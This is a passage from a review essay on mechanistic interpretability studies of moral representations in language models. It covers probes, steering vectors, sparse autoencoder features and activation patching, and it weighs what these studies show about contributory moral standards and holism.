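The directions in OLMo-2 1B showed no sign of the two groups that the theory predicts. At layer 7, the average cosine was 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them. There are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, and the predicted division never ranked above fourth. Even if it had ranked first, the p-value would have been 0.10, so the test could not have confirmed the grouping at the usual 5% level.

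Yu and colleagues studied five of the concerns in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They started with published one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play, and used GPT-5-mini to expand the set to about 200 per concern. People rated the generated scenarios about as wrong as the originals. Yu and colleagues found the direction for each concern by comparing its scenarios with breaches of social convention, which should remove whatever moral wrongs have in common with oddness or bad manners.

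They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. All five directions separated labelled posts from a non-moral comparison group in all seven base models (the versions without instruction tuning). But the separation was modest. In the best base model, Qwen2.5 7B, a labelled post scored higher than a comparison post about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each figure comes from the layer with the greatest separation, so the results look somewhat better than they would at a layer chosen in advance.

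The concerns were less clearly separated from one another. In all 14 models, posts about loyalty were almost impossible to tell apart from posts about authority, and the two were also the closest pair at layer 7 in OLMo-2 1B. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and sanctity was distinct from the rest in 12. The models seem to have roughly three clusters: care, sanctity, and a mixture of fairness, loyalty and authority. Yu and colleagues' description of the concerns as highly separable fits care and sanctity better than the others.

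Sentence embeddings show even less separation unless they are trained with moral labels. *Morality is Non-Binary* used 35,108 tweets that people had labelled either as non-moral or with values from a list of ten (the five concerns and their opposites). Embeddings from an existing model formed no visible clusters by value, and further training on the tweets without their labels didn't help. Clusters appeared only after contrastive training with the labels, which moves embeddings of tweets with the same label closer together and the others further apart.

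The researchers also checked the embeddings against a separate dictionary of moral words by sorting the words into ten clusters. When they named each cluster after its most common value, 56% of the words matched their cluster's name in the original embeddings and 71% did after training with labels. Two clusters fit the original embeddings best, which the researchers connect with the single moral direction from "don't" to "do".

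Embeddings can contain information about moral values even if they don't cluster by value. In an earlier thesis on the same embeddings, Park trained a linear classifier to read the labels from them. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 39.4 out of 100 across the labels. This is well above guessing, though below the 56.7 achieved after labelled training. Differences between moral values may be present in the embeddings but smaller than differences in subject or style, which then determine the clusters. Reblitz-Richardson found the same pattern in OLMo-2 7B. Automatic clusters of moral sentences barely matched the six concerns, although probes could easily identify the concerns.

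### Steering towards a concern

Yu and colleagues also steered the models with these directions and had them answer a questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the care direction, for example, should raise the score on the care questions, and subtracting it should lower the score. Scores changed as expected, and almost linearly, for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. Steering lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked.

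The figure of 68 is less impressive than it looks because it counts every combination in which at least one layer worked. They tried every layer and, where possible, kept the one with the steepest rise among those with a good straight-line fit. They also scored each direction only on its own questions, so a direction that made a model give higher ratings to everything would have passed too.

A second experiment partly answers that objection. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along the difference between care and authority, and gave them a questionnaire about general values, correcting for any tendency to give high ratings. Steering towards care should make the models rate universalism and benevolence as more important, and tradition and conformity as less important. Of the 56 shifts in these four values, 43 were in the predicted direction. The results varied a lot between models, and the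 base version of Mistral 7B shifted in the opposite direction on all four values. Answers to a question about political views shifted as predicted in only 4 models.

Reblitz-Richardson also steered OLMo-2 7B with these directions, and each one mainly affected text about its own moral concern. But the experiment didn't include random directions for comparison, and the largest effects came from additions far stronger than would normally occur in the model.

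### Standards or topics

A direction for care might represent a contributory standard, or it might only mark that a text is about people's welfare. The sentences "the nurse comforts a patient" and "the nurse mocks a patient" are both about care. A direction that only marks the topic would give both a high score, while a standard would have to push the verdict up for the first and down for the second.

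Much of the evidence could be explained by models separating topics rather than kinds of moral concern. In OLMo-2 1B, the direction for liberty was closer to the direction for authority than to the one for fairness. Liberty and authority often favour opposite verdicts, but stories about oppression tend to feature people in power, which may explain why the directions were close. In the tweets, care and purity were close partly because both kinds of tweet mentioned God, especially after Hurricane Sandy. Betrayal and subversion were close partly because both kinds mentioned Obama and protests.

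Yu and colleagues examined their directions in more detail with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very long list. In two of the models, about 64 of roughly 131,000 features are active for each token. The researchers took the ten features closest to each concern's direction at every fourth layer, and GPT-5.1 described the web pages that activated them most. People checked the descriptions and corrected about 8%.

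Some features look moral, such as one for graphic descriptions of extreme suffering. Others are plainly topical, such as one for assistants' job titles under authority and one for the quality of scientific studies under fairness. The paper gives a feature for emotional distress as an example of care, but its table lists the same feature under authority and describes it as organisational management. Steering with the ten features together changed the questionnaire scores more than steering with the original direction did in 17 of 20 cases, so a mixture of moral and topical features can have a strong effect.

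The steering results are the best evidence that the models represent more than topics, because the care direction changed the weight of care in the models' answers. But Delphi's agreement with general statements was a poor guide to its verdicts on cases, and the same may be true of these models. None of these studies measured whether a case's position along the care direction affects its verdict. A contributory standard would require that more harm lower the verdict, whatever else the case contained.

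The same gap weakens Yu and colleagues' claim that separate directions support Moral Foundations Theory over the view that morality is all about harm. A person who condemned cheating and disloyalty only because they hurt people would still know that the two are different subjects.

### Dilemmas and holism

Reblitz-Richardson also examined what happens when two concerns conflict. Claude wrote 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of concerns. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, a new probe learned to separate the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

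If a model represents such a dilemma as care plus authority, the new direction should lie in the plane that contains the directions for care and authority. Reblitz-Richardson measured the share $S$ of the dilemma direction that does. If the two component directions, $a$ and $b$, are at right angles and all directions have length 1, the share is

$$S = (d \cdot a)^2 + (d \cdot b)^2,$$

where $d$ is the dilemma direction. Cosines of 0.25 with each component would give 0.125. For components that aren't at right angles, a correction avoids counting their overlap twice.

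The average share was 0.118, using the best layer for each pair of concerns. It was 0.044 for the planes of unrelated concerns and would be about 0.001 for random directions. The two components contributed almost equally. A dilemma's direction therefore partly reflects the concerns involved, but about 88% of it lies outside their plane.

Changing the text alone would be expected to leave that large a remainder. The two directions for care in OLMo-2 7B came from different sets of sentences, neither about conflict, and had a cosine of 0.19, so by the same measure they share only about 4%. The dilemmas also differ in style from the text behind the original directions, since they are short narratives rather than plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that this difference probably explains part of the remainder, but suggests that much of the remainder represents tension and trade-offs. A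 holist might instead take it as a sign that the model treats a conflict as a new whole, in which care and authority no longer have separate roles. Testing short narratives about a single concern would show how much of the remainder comes from the difference in style.

The result counts somewhat against ultra holism, the view that the parts of a case contribute nothing separately. Each dilemma's direction overlapped with its own two concerns 2.7 times as much as with unrelated ones, which there would be no reason to expect if the model represented each dilemma as an indivisible whole. Dilemmas that shared one concern were also more alike than those that shared none, with average cosines of 0.273 and 0.196 at layer 13.

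Neither finding is evidence for or against the milder forms of holism. Holists and their opponents disagree about whether relieving agony always counts in favour of an action. The probes learned to recognise dilemmas rather than to predict verdicts on them, so they can't show whether the patient's agony counted for or against what the nurse did. A model could represent agony in the same way in every dilemma and still let it count differently from case to case. Weak contributory standards are also compatible with a large remainder, because they allow one concern to change how much another counts.

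## Interventions that test what moral representations do

A language model could represent a patient's pain in detail and still give the same verdict whether or not the patient was suffering. Probes like those for care and authority wouldn't reveal this. To test for it, researchers have to change the representation while the model runs and check whether the verdict changes.

### Readable and used information

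Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first, $h_1$, measures how bad an action is, and the second, $h_2$, is 1 if the action happens in a hospital and 0 if it doesn't. The output is

$$y = -1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2.$$

A probe can decode the setting perfectly from $h_2$, but switching $h_2$ from 0 to 1 never changes the verdict. Language models probably also contain a lot of information that can be decoded but doesn't affect their moral verdicts, because a story's setting helps predict its next words even when it has no bearing on whether someone acted wrongly.

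A probe may also measure something other than what its label suggests. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five kinds of ethical judgment in six models with 4 to 72 billion weights: deontology (judging by duties and rules), utilitarianism, virtue, justice and everyday moral common sense. Probes for deontology partly worked on scenarios about virtue, while those for common sense failed badly on justice, so the models seem to represent more than one scale of acceptability. But later checks showed that the probes relied partly on the fixed wording of the benchmark questions, so some of the differences between probes may reflect question format.

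Xu and colleagues also found that models' answers varied more on scenarios where the deontological and utilitarian probes disagreed. One would expect this if both kinds of information influenced the verdict, but a scenario's difficulty could separately cause both the disagreement and the variation.

### Copying, removing and adding activity

Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. A researcher runs the model on "Comforting a crying child is" and saves the output of every attention head. The researcher then runs it on "Mocking a crying child is", but replaces one head's output with the output saved from that head. The rest of the model computes as usual. If this makes the model more likely to predict "good" as the next word, that head's output affects the answer.

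Ablation removes activity. The researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many prompts, so that later layers receive a typical value with no information about the case. One can also remove a single direction $d$ of length 1 from a hidden state $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\, d.$$

If $h$ is (3, 1) and $d$ is (1, 0), removing the direction $d$ from $h$ leaves (0, 1). Steering instead adds the direction, changing $h$ to $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

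Each method can mislead. Suppose two heads detect killing, and the verdict depends on whichever responds more strongly. Removing either head alone then changes nothing, even though the verdict depends on detecting killing. In steering, a large enough push in almost any direction will change some answers, so researchers compare the chosen direction with random ones. Even a direction that has a larger effect than random ones may change answers through something other than the concept it is named after. This is a serious problem in research on morality, because moral and comparison prompts often differ in several ways.

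### Moral pairs against other norms

The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the model's next word could be responding to any of these. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026), Liga, Yu and Magnini tried to separate these possibilities by writing pairs of short phrases in which a small change makes the phrase better or worse by a particular standard.

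| Standard | Better | Worse | Rest of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting | Mocking | a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting | Forgetting | the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting | Avoiding | the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | Trimming | Hacking | the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying | Trusting | a surprising statistic before citing it |

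Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which standard each was meant to test, and the researchers kept 227. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved one of the other four standards, and 40 described things, such as a harvest after good or bad weather. The annotators scored how far the difference within each pair was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3, and gave the moral pairs 2.8 on average and the pairs about other standards 0.2.

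Liga and colleagues tested seven pretrained models with 1 to 14 billion weights and their instruction-tuned versions. Each phrase followed two example sentences and ended in "is morally" or just "is". To score each phrase, the researchers added up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "right", and subtracted those of 14 negative ones. They measured a model's preference for the better version of a phrase as the difference between the two versions' scores.

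They had already used an earlier set of moral pairs to pick ten heads in each model whose effects on moral answers most exceeded their effects on control pairs. Comparing raw effects can be deceptive, however. In the pretrained models, between 86% and 100% of *all* heads had larger effects on those moral pairs than on the controls, which had different endings and answer words. For the new test, the researchers therefore gave all pairs the same endings and answer words, and divided each head's effect on a pair by the total for all heads:

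$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|},$$

where $e_{ih}$ is the effect of copying head $h$ on pair $i$. Suppose the effects of all heads add up to 0.50 on a moral pair, with 0.10 coming from the ten chosen heads, and to 0.25 on an etiquette pair, with 0.05 coming from the ten. The raw effects are twice as large on the moral pair, but the share is 20% on both.

The results for the new pairs were close to this. Pooled over the 14 models, the share on moral pairs divided by the share on pairs about other norms was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The researchers had decided beforehand that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would be too close to 1 for the heads to count as specifically moral. The results for single models are less firm than the pooled result, since their intervals lay entirely within these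 limits in 8 models with the word and in 5 without it. But no model had a much larger share on moral pairs than on the others.

Without the word "morally", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they were not just responding to that word either. The way they were chosen was also not the problem, because when the researchers chose ten new heads using half of the moral pairs, those heads showed almost no preference for the remaining moral pairs. The ratio was 1.04 with the word and 0.99 without it.

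### Removing the ten heads

Copying shows that the heads can affect an answer. To measure how much the answer depends on them, Liga and colleagues ablated the ten heads by replacing their output with its average. The table gives the share of the models' preference for the better version that disappeared as a result.

| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in "is morally", after two example sentences | 23% | 28% |
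| Ends in "is", after the same sentences | 18% | 21% |
| Ends in "is", with no example sentences | 24% | 22% |
| Asks whether the phrase is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| Ends in "is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| Asks for a choice between the two versions | 24% | 21% |

The heads also mattered for text that the researchers hadn't written. They took 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half labeled acceptable, such as training a large dog to shake hands, and half labeled unacceptable, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the two groups by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

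The evidence is weakest for choices between two options, where the answer is a letter rather than a word like "good" or "wrong". For moral pairs, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models. For pairs about other norms, it did so in 7. In the remaining models, the heads may mainly help put an evaluation into words.

The heads are not specific to norms either. The researchers also tested pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. Without the word "morally", the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms, so they seem to be part of a very general system for telling good from bad. Tone may account for some of this, because words like "mocking" and "hacking" sound negative on their own. Pairs that differ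 only in a neutral word, such as "with" or "without", would be a better test of the heads.

### Features for a word and directions for a standard

Researchers sometimes call a feature of a sparse autoencoder moral because it is active on moral prompts and inactive on neutral ones. Liga and colleagues found between 37 and 222 such features in each of 14 autoencoders. Most responded to the last word of the prompt. When a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally", the features were 70% to 99% as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. On moral phrases without "morally", their activity fell to between 1% and 33% of its former level. "Ethically" activated them about four fifths as strongly as "morally", and "socially" about half as strongly.

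Researchers could mistake this cue for moral content. The autoencoders captured little of what changed between the two versions of a pair, so the models may still have moral features.

The models do represent which standard a case involves. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time. A classifier could also identify the standard from the output of the ten heads 83% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But it did equally well on the output of ten random heads, which had far less effect on the verdict. We can therefore infer very little about what a head contributes from the fact that a classifier can identify the standard from its output.

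To test whether this information affects verdicts, the researchers found a direction linked to words like "morality" and "ethics" in the eight smallest models. They removed the direction or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight models, this weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and weakened the preference on other pairs less or not at all. The models make some use of the fact that a matter is moral, but most of the verdict doesn't depend on that direction.

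Topic can't explain everything the models represent about standards. The researchers wrote 23 sets of phrases that differ in who bears the harm, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt versus your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral case in 90% of these sets. The models' preferences were also stronger when the harm fell on others in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and weaker in none. This is consistent with harm to others carrying extra weight, though 23 sets are too few to show that it always does.

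### What shared machinery leaves open

The results fit the idea that models have a general sense of good and bad, but they don't rule out implicit principles. Suppose one unit in a network computes

$$e = -3 \times \text{harm} - 1 \times \text{rudeness},$$

and the answer depends only on $e$. Copying the unit's value from one case to another changes moral verdicts and verdicts about manners alike, and removing it destroys both. A researcher who examined only this unit would find no moral component. Yet the network has a contributory standard against harm and another against rudeness, in the weights of −3 and −1 that feed the unit.

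The same unit could also get its value from a table of remembered cases, without applying any standard. Copying and removing $e$ would give the same results either way. Whether a network has learned principles therefore depends on what happens before the shared heads produce their output. Liga and colleagues found that these heads receive much of their input from the words that differ between the two versions. They didn't test whether a feature such as deception always shifts the heads' output in the same direction.

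### Steering towards Kant or Mill

A model that could shift between ethical theories might have a separate representation of each. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) examined steering towards Kantian deontology, which concerns the rule behind an act, and utilitarianism, which concerns the act's effects on welfare. Researchers usually build a Kantian steering vector by subtracting the hidden states under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction to reason as a Kantian. But the Kantian instruction both requires an ethical theory and specifies which one, so the vector may produce ethical reasoning in general rather than Kantian reasoning in particular.

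Their competing-target test compares the vector with a utilitarian vector built in the same way. An evaluator, itself a language model, scores every response from 0 to 1 for how well it applies each theory. If $Y_t(v)$ is the score for theory $t$ under vector $v$, the specificity of theory $t$'s own vector $v_t$, compared with its rival's vector $v_r$, is

$$\text{specificity}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_r).$$

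Suppose both scores are 0.50 without steering. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.70 and the utilitarian score to 0.60, while the utilitarian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.68 and the utilitarian score to 0.62. The Kantian score rises by 0.20 with the Kantian vector and by 0.18 with the utilitarian vector, so the specificity is only 0.02. Testing the Kantian vector alone would miss this. The specificity for the utilitarian score is also 0.02.

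Xu and Sun built the vectors from 64 published dilemmas and tested them on eight others, then later on 24 more. They set 1/12, or about 0.083, as the smallest useful specificity. The table gives results for the most common way of building the vectors. The first column shows how much a written instruction moved responses towards the theory it named and away from the other. The second column shows the same thing for the vectors, as specificity averaged over the two theories.

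| Model | Written instruction | Steering vectors | Identical responses under both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 33% |

In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or fabricate evidence. OLMo recommended following the policy in every condition. Its ordinary response scored 0.83 for both theories. An instruction to reason as a Kantian changed the scores to 1.00 and 0.00. Under either vector, the scores stayed at 0.83, and the two responses were almost identical in wording.

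### Shared and specific parts

To explain why the vectors behave alike, Xu and Sun split them into the part they share, $s$, and the part that distinguishes them, $d$:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d.$$

If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is $c$, the squared length of the shared part $s$ is $(1+c)/2$ and that of the specific part $d$ is $(1-c)/2$. The cosines in the three models were between 0.85 and 0.90, so the specific part makes up between 5% and 8% of each vector's squared length and the shared part makes up the rest.

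The shared part closely resembled the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical theory. It resembled the effect of adding a paragraph of unrelated text much less, so it isn't just a response to longer prompts. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, had much lower cosines of 0.2 to 0.5. The test can detect vectors that work, because at twice their natural size these tone vectors did move responses towards their own tone in all three models, by 25% to 40% as much as a written instruction.

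*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (2026) is a wider study of six moral systems in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It reports that each system has its own direction, but that the directions can partly replace one another when researchers use them to change the models' answers. All of them lie in a small shared set of directions related to approval. Models already have this set after pretraining, so it doesn't depend on training them to answer moral questions.

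### Why a failed vector doesn't show an absence

Written instructions clearly separated the two theories, so the models must process the difference somewhere. Xu and Sun looked for it by steering with the specific part alone. At its natural size, the specific part had only about a tenth of an instruction's effect, no more than a random direction had. At larger sizes, it had between a quarter and four tenths of an instruction's effect before the writing became too incoherent or inaccurate, while a random direction of similar size had at most an eighth. The specific part therefore has some effect, but the much larger shared part makes it hard to detect in the ordinary vectors.

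They also copied the last prompt token's state at every layer from a run with an instruction into a run without one. This exactly reproduced the instructed run's next-word predictions, but the full response hardly moved towards the requested theory. This is probably because a model generating a long answer keeps drawing on the instruction's own tokens, which are missing from the patched run. A researcher who patched or steered only at the last token could wrongly conclude that the model had no representation of the theory.

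Such tests might miss implicit principles in the same way. If a model represents the killing at one word and the self-defence at another, and combines them gradually as it writes, no single state has to contain the whole principle.

These results are limited evidence about moral judgment because the scores measure the reasons in a response, not the verdict. A second evaluator agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian scores, although its scores led to the same conclusions about the vectors. Also, a model told to reason as a Kantian is following a stated principle rather than an implicit one.

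### Interventions that do separate rules from consequences

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report much stronger control over the same two theories in three older models. They looked for layers where some attention heads carry information relevant to both theories but pass it to partly different units for each. They then blocked the path from those shared heads to the units associated with one theory. On 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, Llama 2 7B favoured utilitarianism 62% of the time without intervention, 84% with the deontological path blocked and 20% with the utilitarian path blocked. In Vicuna 7B, blocking the deontological path lowered the figure from 81% to 61%, the opposite of the intended effect.

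The percentages come from the relative probabilities of the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology" after the opening "From a". The researchers also chose the units by how closely their weights matched the model's output weights for words like these. An intervention could therefore change which theory an answer names without changing how the model judges the case. Yuan and colleagues report that human evaluation supported their method, but the cheating dilemma shows that the reasons a model gives can change completely while the action it recommends stays the same.

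In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Eugenie Shi measured verdicts directly by asking Qwen2.5 7B whether an action was acceptable, either given a social rule or considering its effects on those involved. Shi then took the direction that separates the two kinds of question and added it to the model's hidden states. On rule questions whose correct answer was "acceptable", this made the odds of an accepting answer about 7.6 times higher on average. The mean shift was slightly larger than the typical variation between cases, and in a separate comparison the direction had more than twice the effect of random directions.

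The steering results are good evidence that the direction can change verdicts, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing how much rules matter. Steering made accepting answers more likely for all four combinations of question type and correct answer. *Rule vs. Consequence* argues against a general push towards "acceptable" using ten scenarios where the rule and consequence questions have opposite correct answers. Steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule questions from 4 to 7 and left the number for the consequence questions at 8. But a general push would produce much the same results, because the consequence questions also moved strongly towards "acceptable". Shi suggests that none of those answers flipped because the model was too confident in them.

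Other checks suggest that the direction reflects the wording of the questions. On 32 newly written questions, a keyword search identified the question type 75% of the time, compared with 59% for a probe of the hidden states. The direction also failed to predict whether the model would reason from rules or consequences on neutral prompts, and removing it had almost no selective effect on verdicts. Other parts of the model may carry the same information, in which case the direction is enough to change a verdict without being necessary for one.

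### An exploratory audit of wording

The direction might affect verdicts through familiar phrases like "given the rule". *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general "vocabulary trap", in which incidental wording activates features linked to a subject, and those features change the verdict even though the morally relevant facts stay the same. The audit is exploratory and records which neurons are most active without changing any of them.

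The audit covers 54 prompts, including 31 versions of the trolley problem with five lives against one. Fifteen of these vary how the five can be saved, from pulling a lever to bribing a bystander, and the rest vary who the people are. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31, recommended against it in one and gave no definite answer in 11. A tool called Transluce supplied machine-written descriptions of the neurons. Only about 5% of the active neurons had descriptions containing ethical terms, and the descriptions of some of the most active ones matched a prompt's setting instead.

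Neither finding shows that the setting decided the verdict. A neuron's description doesn't establish what the neuron does, and a few neurons labelled ethical may have a large effect. The varied verdicts are also hard to interpret, because Dasdan and colleagues kept only one response per prompt, and bribery and deception may be morally relevant in themselves. To test for a vocabulary trap, one could describe the same action in two ways, copy the activity of the setting-related neurons from one run to the other, and see whether the verdict changes too.

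### Copying a moral feature between cases

Patching could test for implicit principles in a similar way. A researcher would take two descriptions that differ only in whether someone kills for money or allows a death for money, and find the activity that accounts for the difference in verdict. The researcher would then copy that activity into cases with other motives and consequences, such as self-defence or saving many lives.

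As in the tests on paired cases, a weak contributory standard against killing predicts that the copied activity will make the model rate every action as less acceptable. Similarity without principles predicts that the model will rate some actions as more acceptable, and that no short list of conditions will specify when this happens. If the model relies on a cue, activity copied from a harmless phrase such as "kills time" should have much the same effect as activity copied from a killing described in violent words, and activity copied from a killing described without any violent word should have much less effect.

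The shared evaluation heads would be a good place to measure the result, since verdicts depend on them whichever standard is applied. The researcher would have to copy activity at all the words that describe the killing, because patching only the last token can miss a distinction the model uses.
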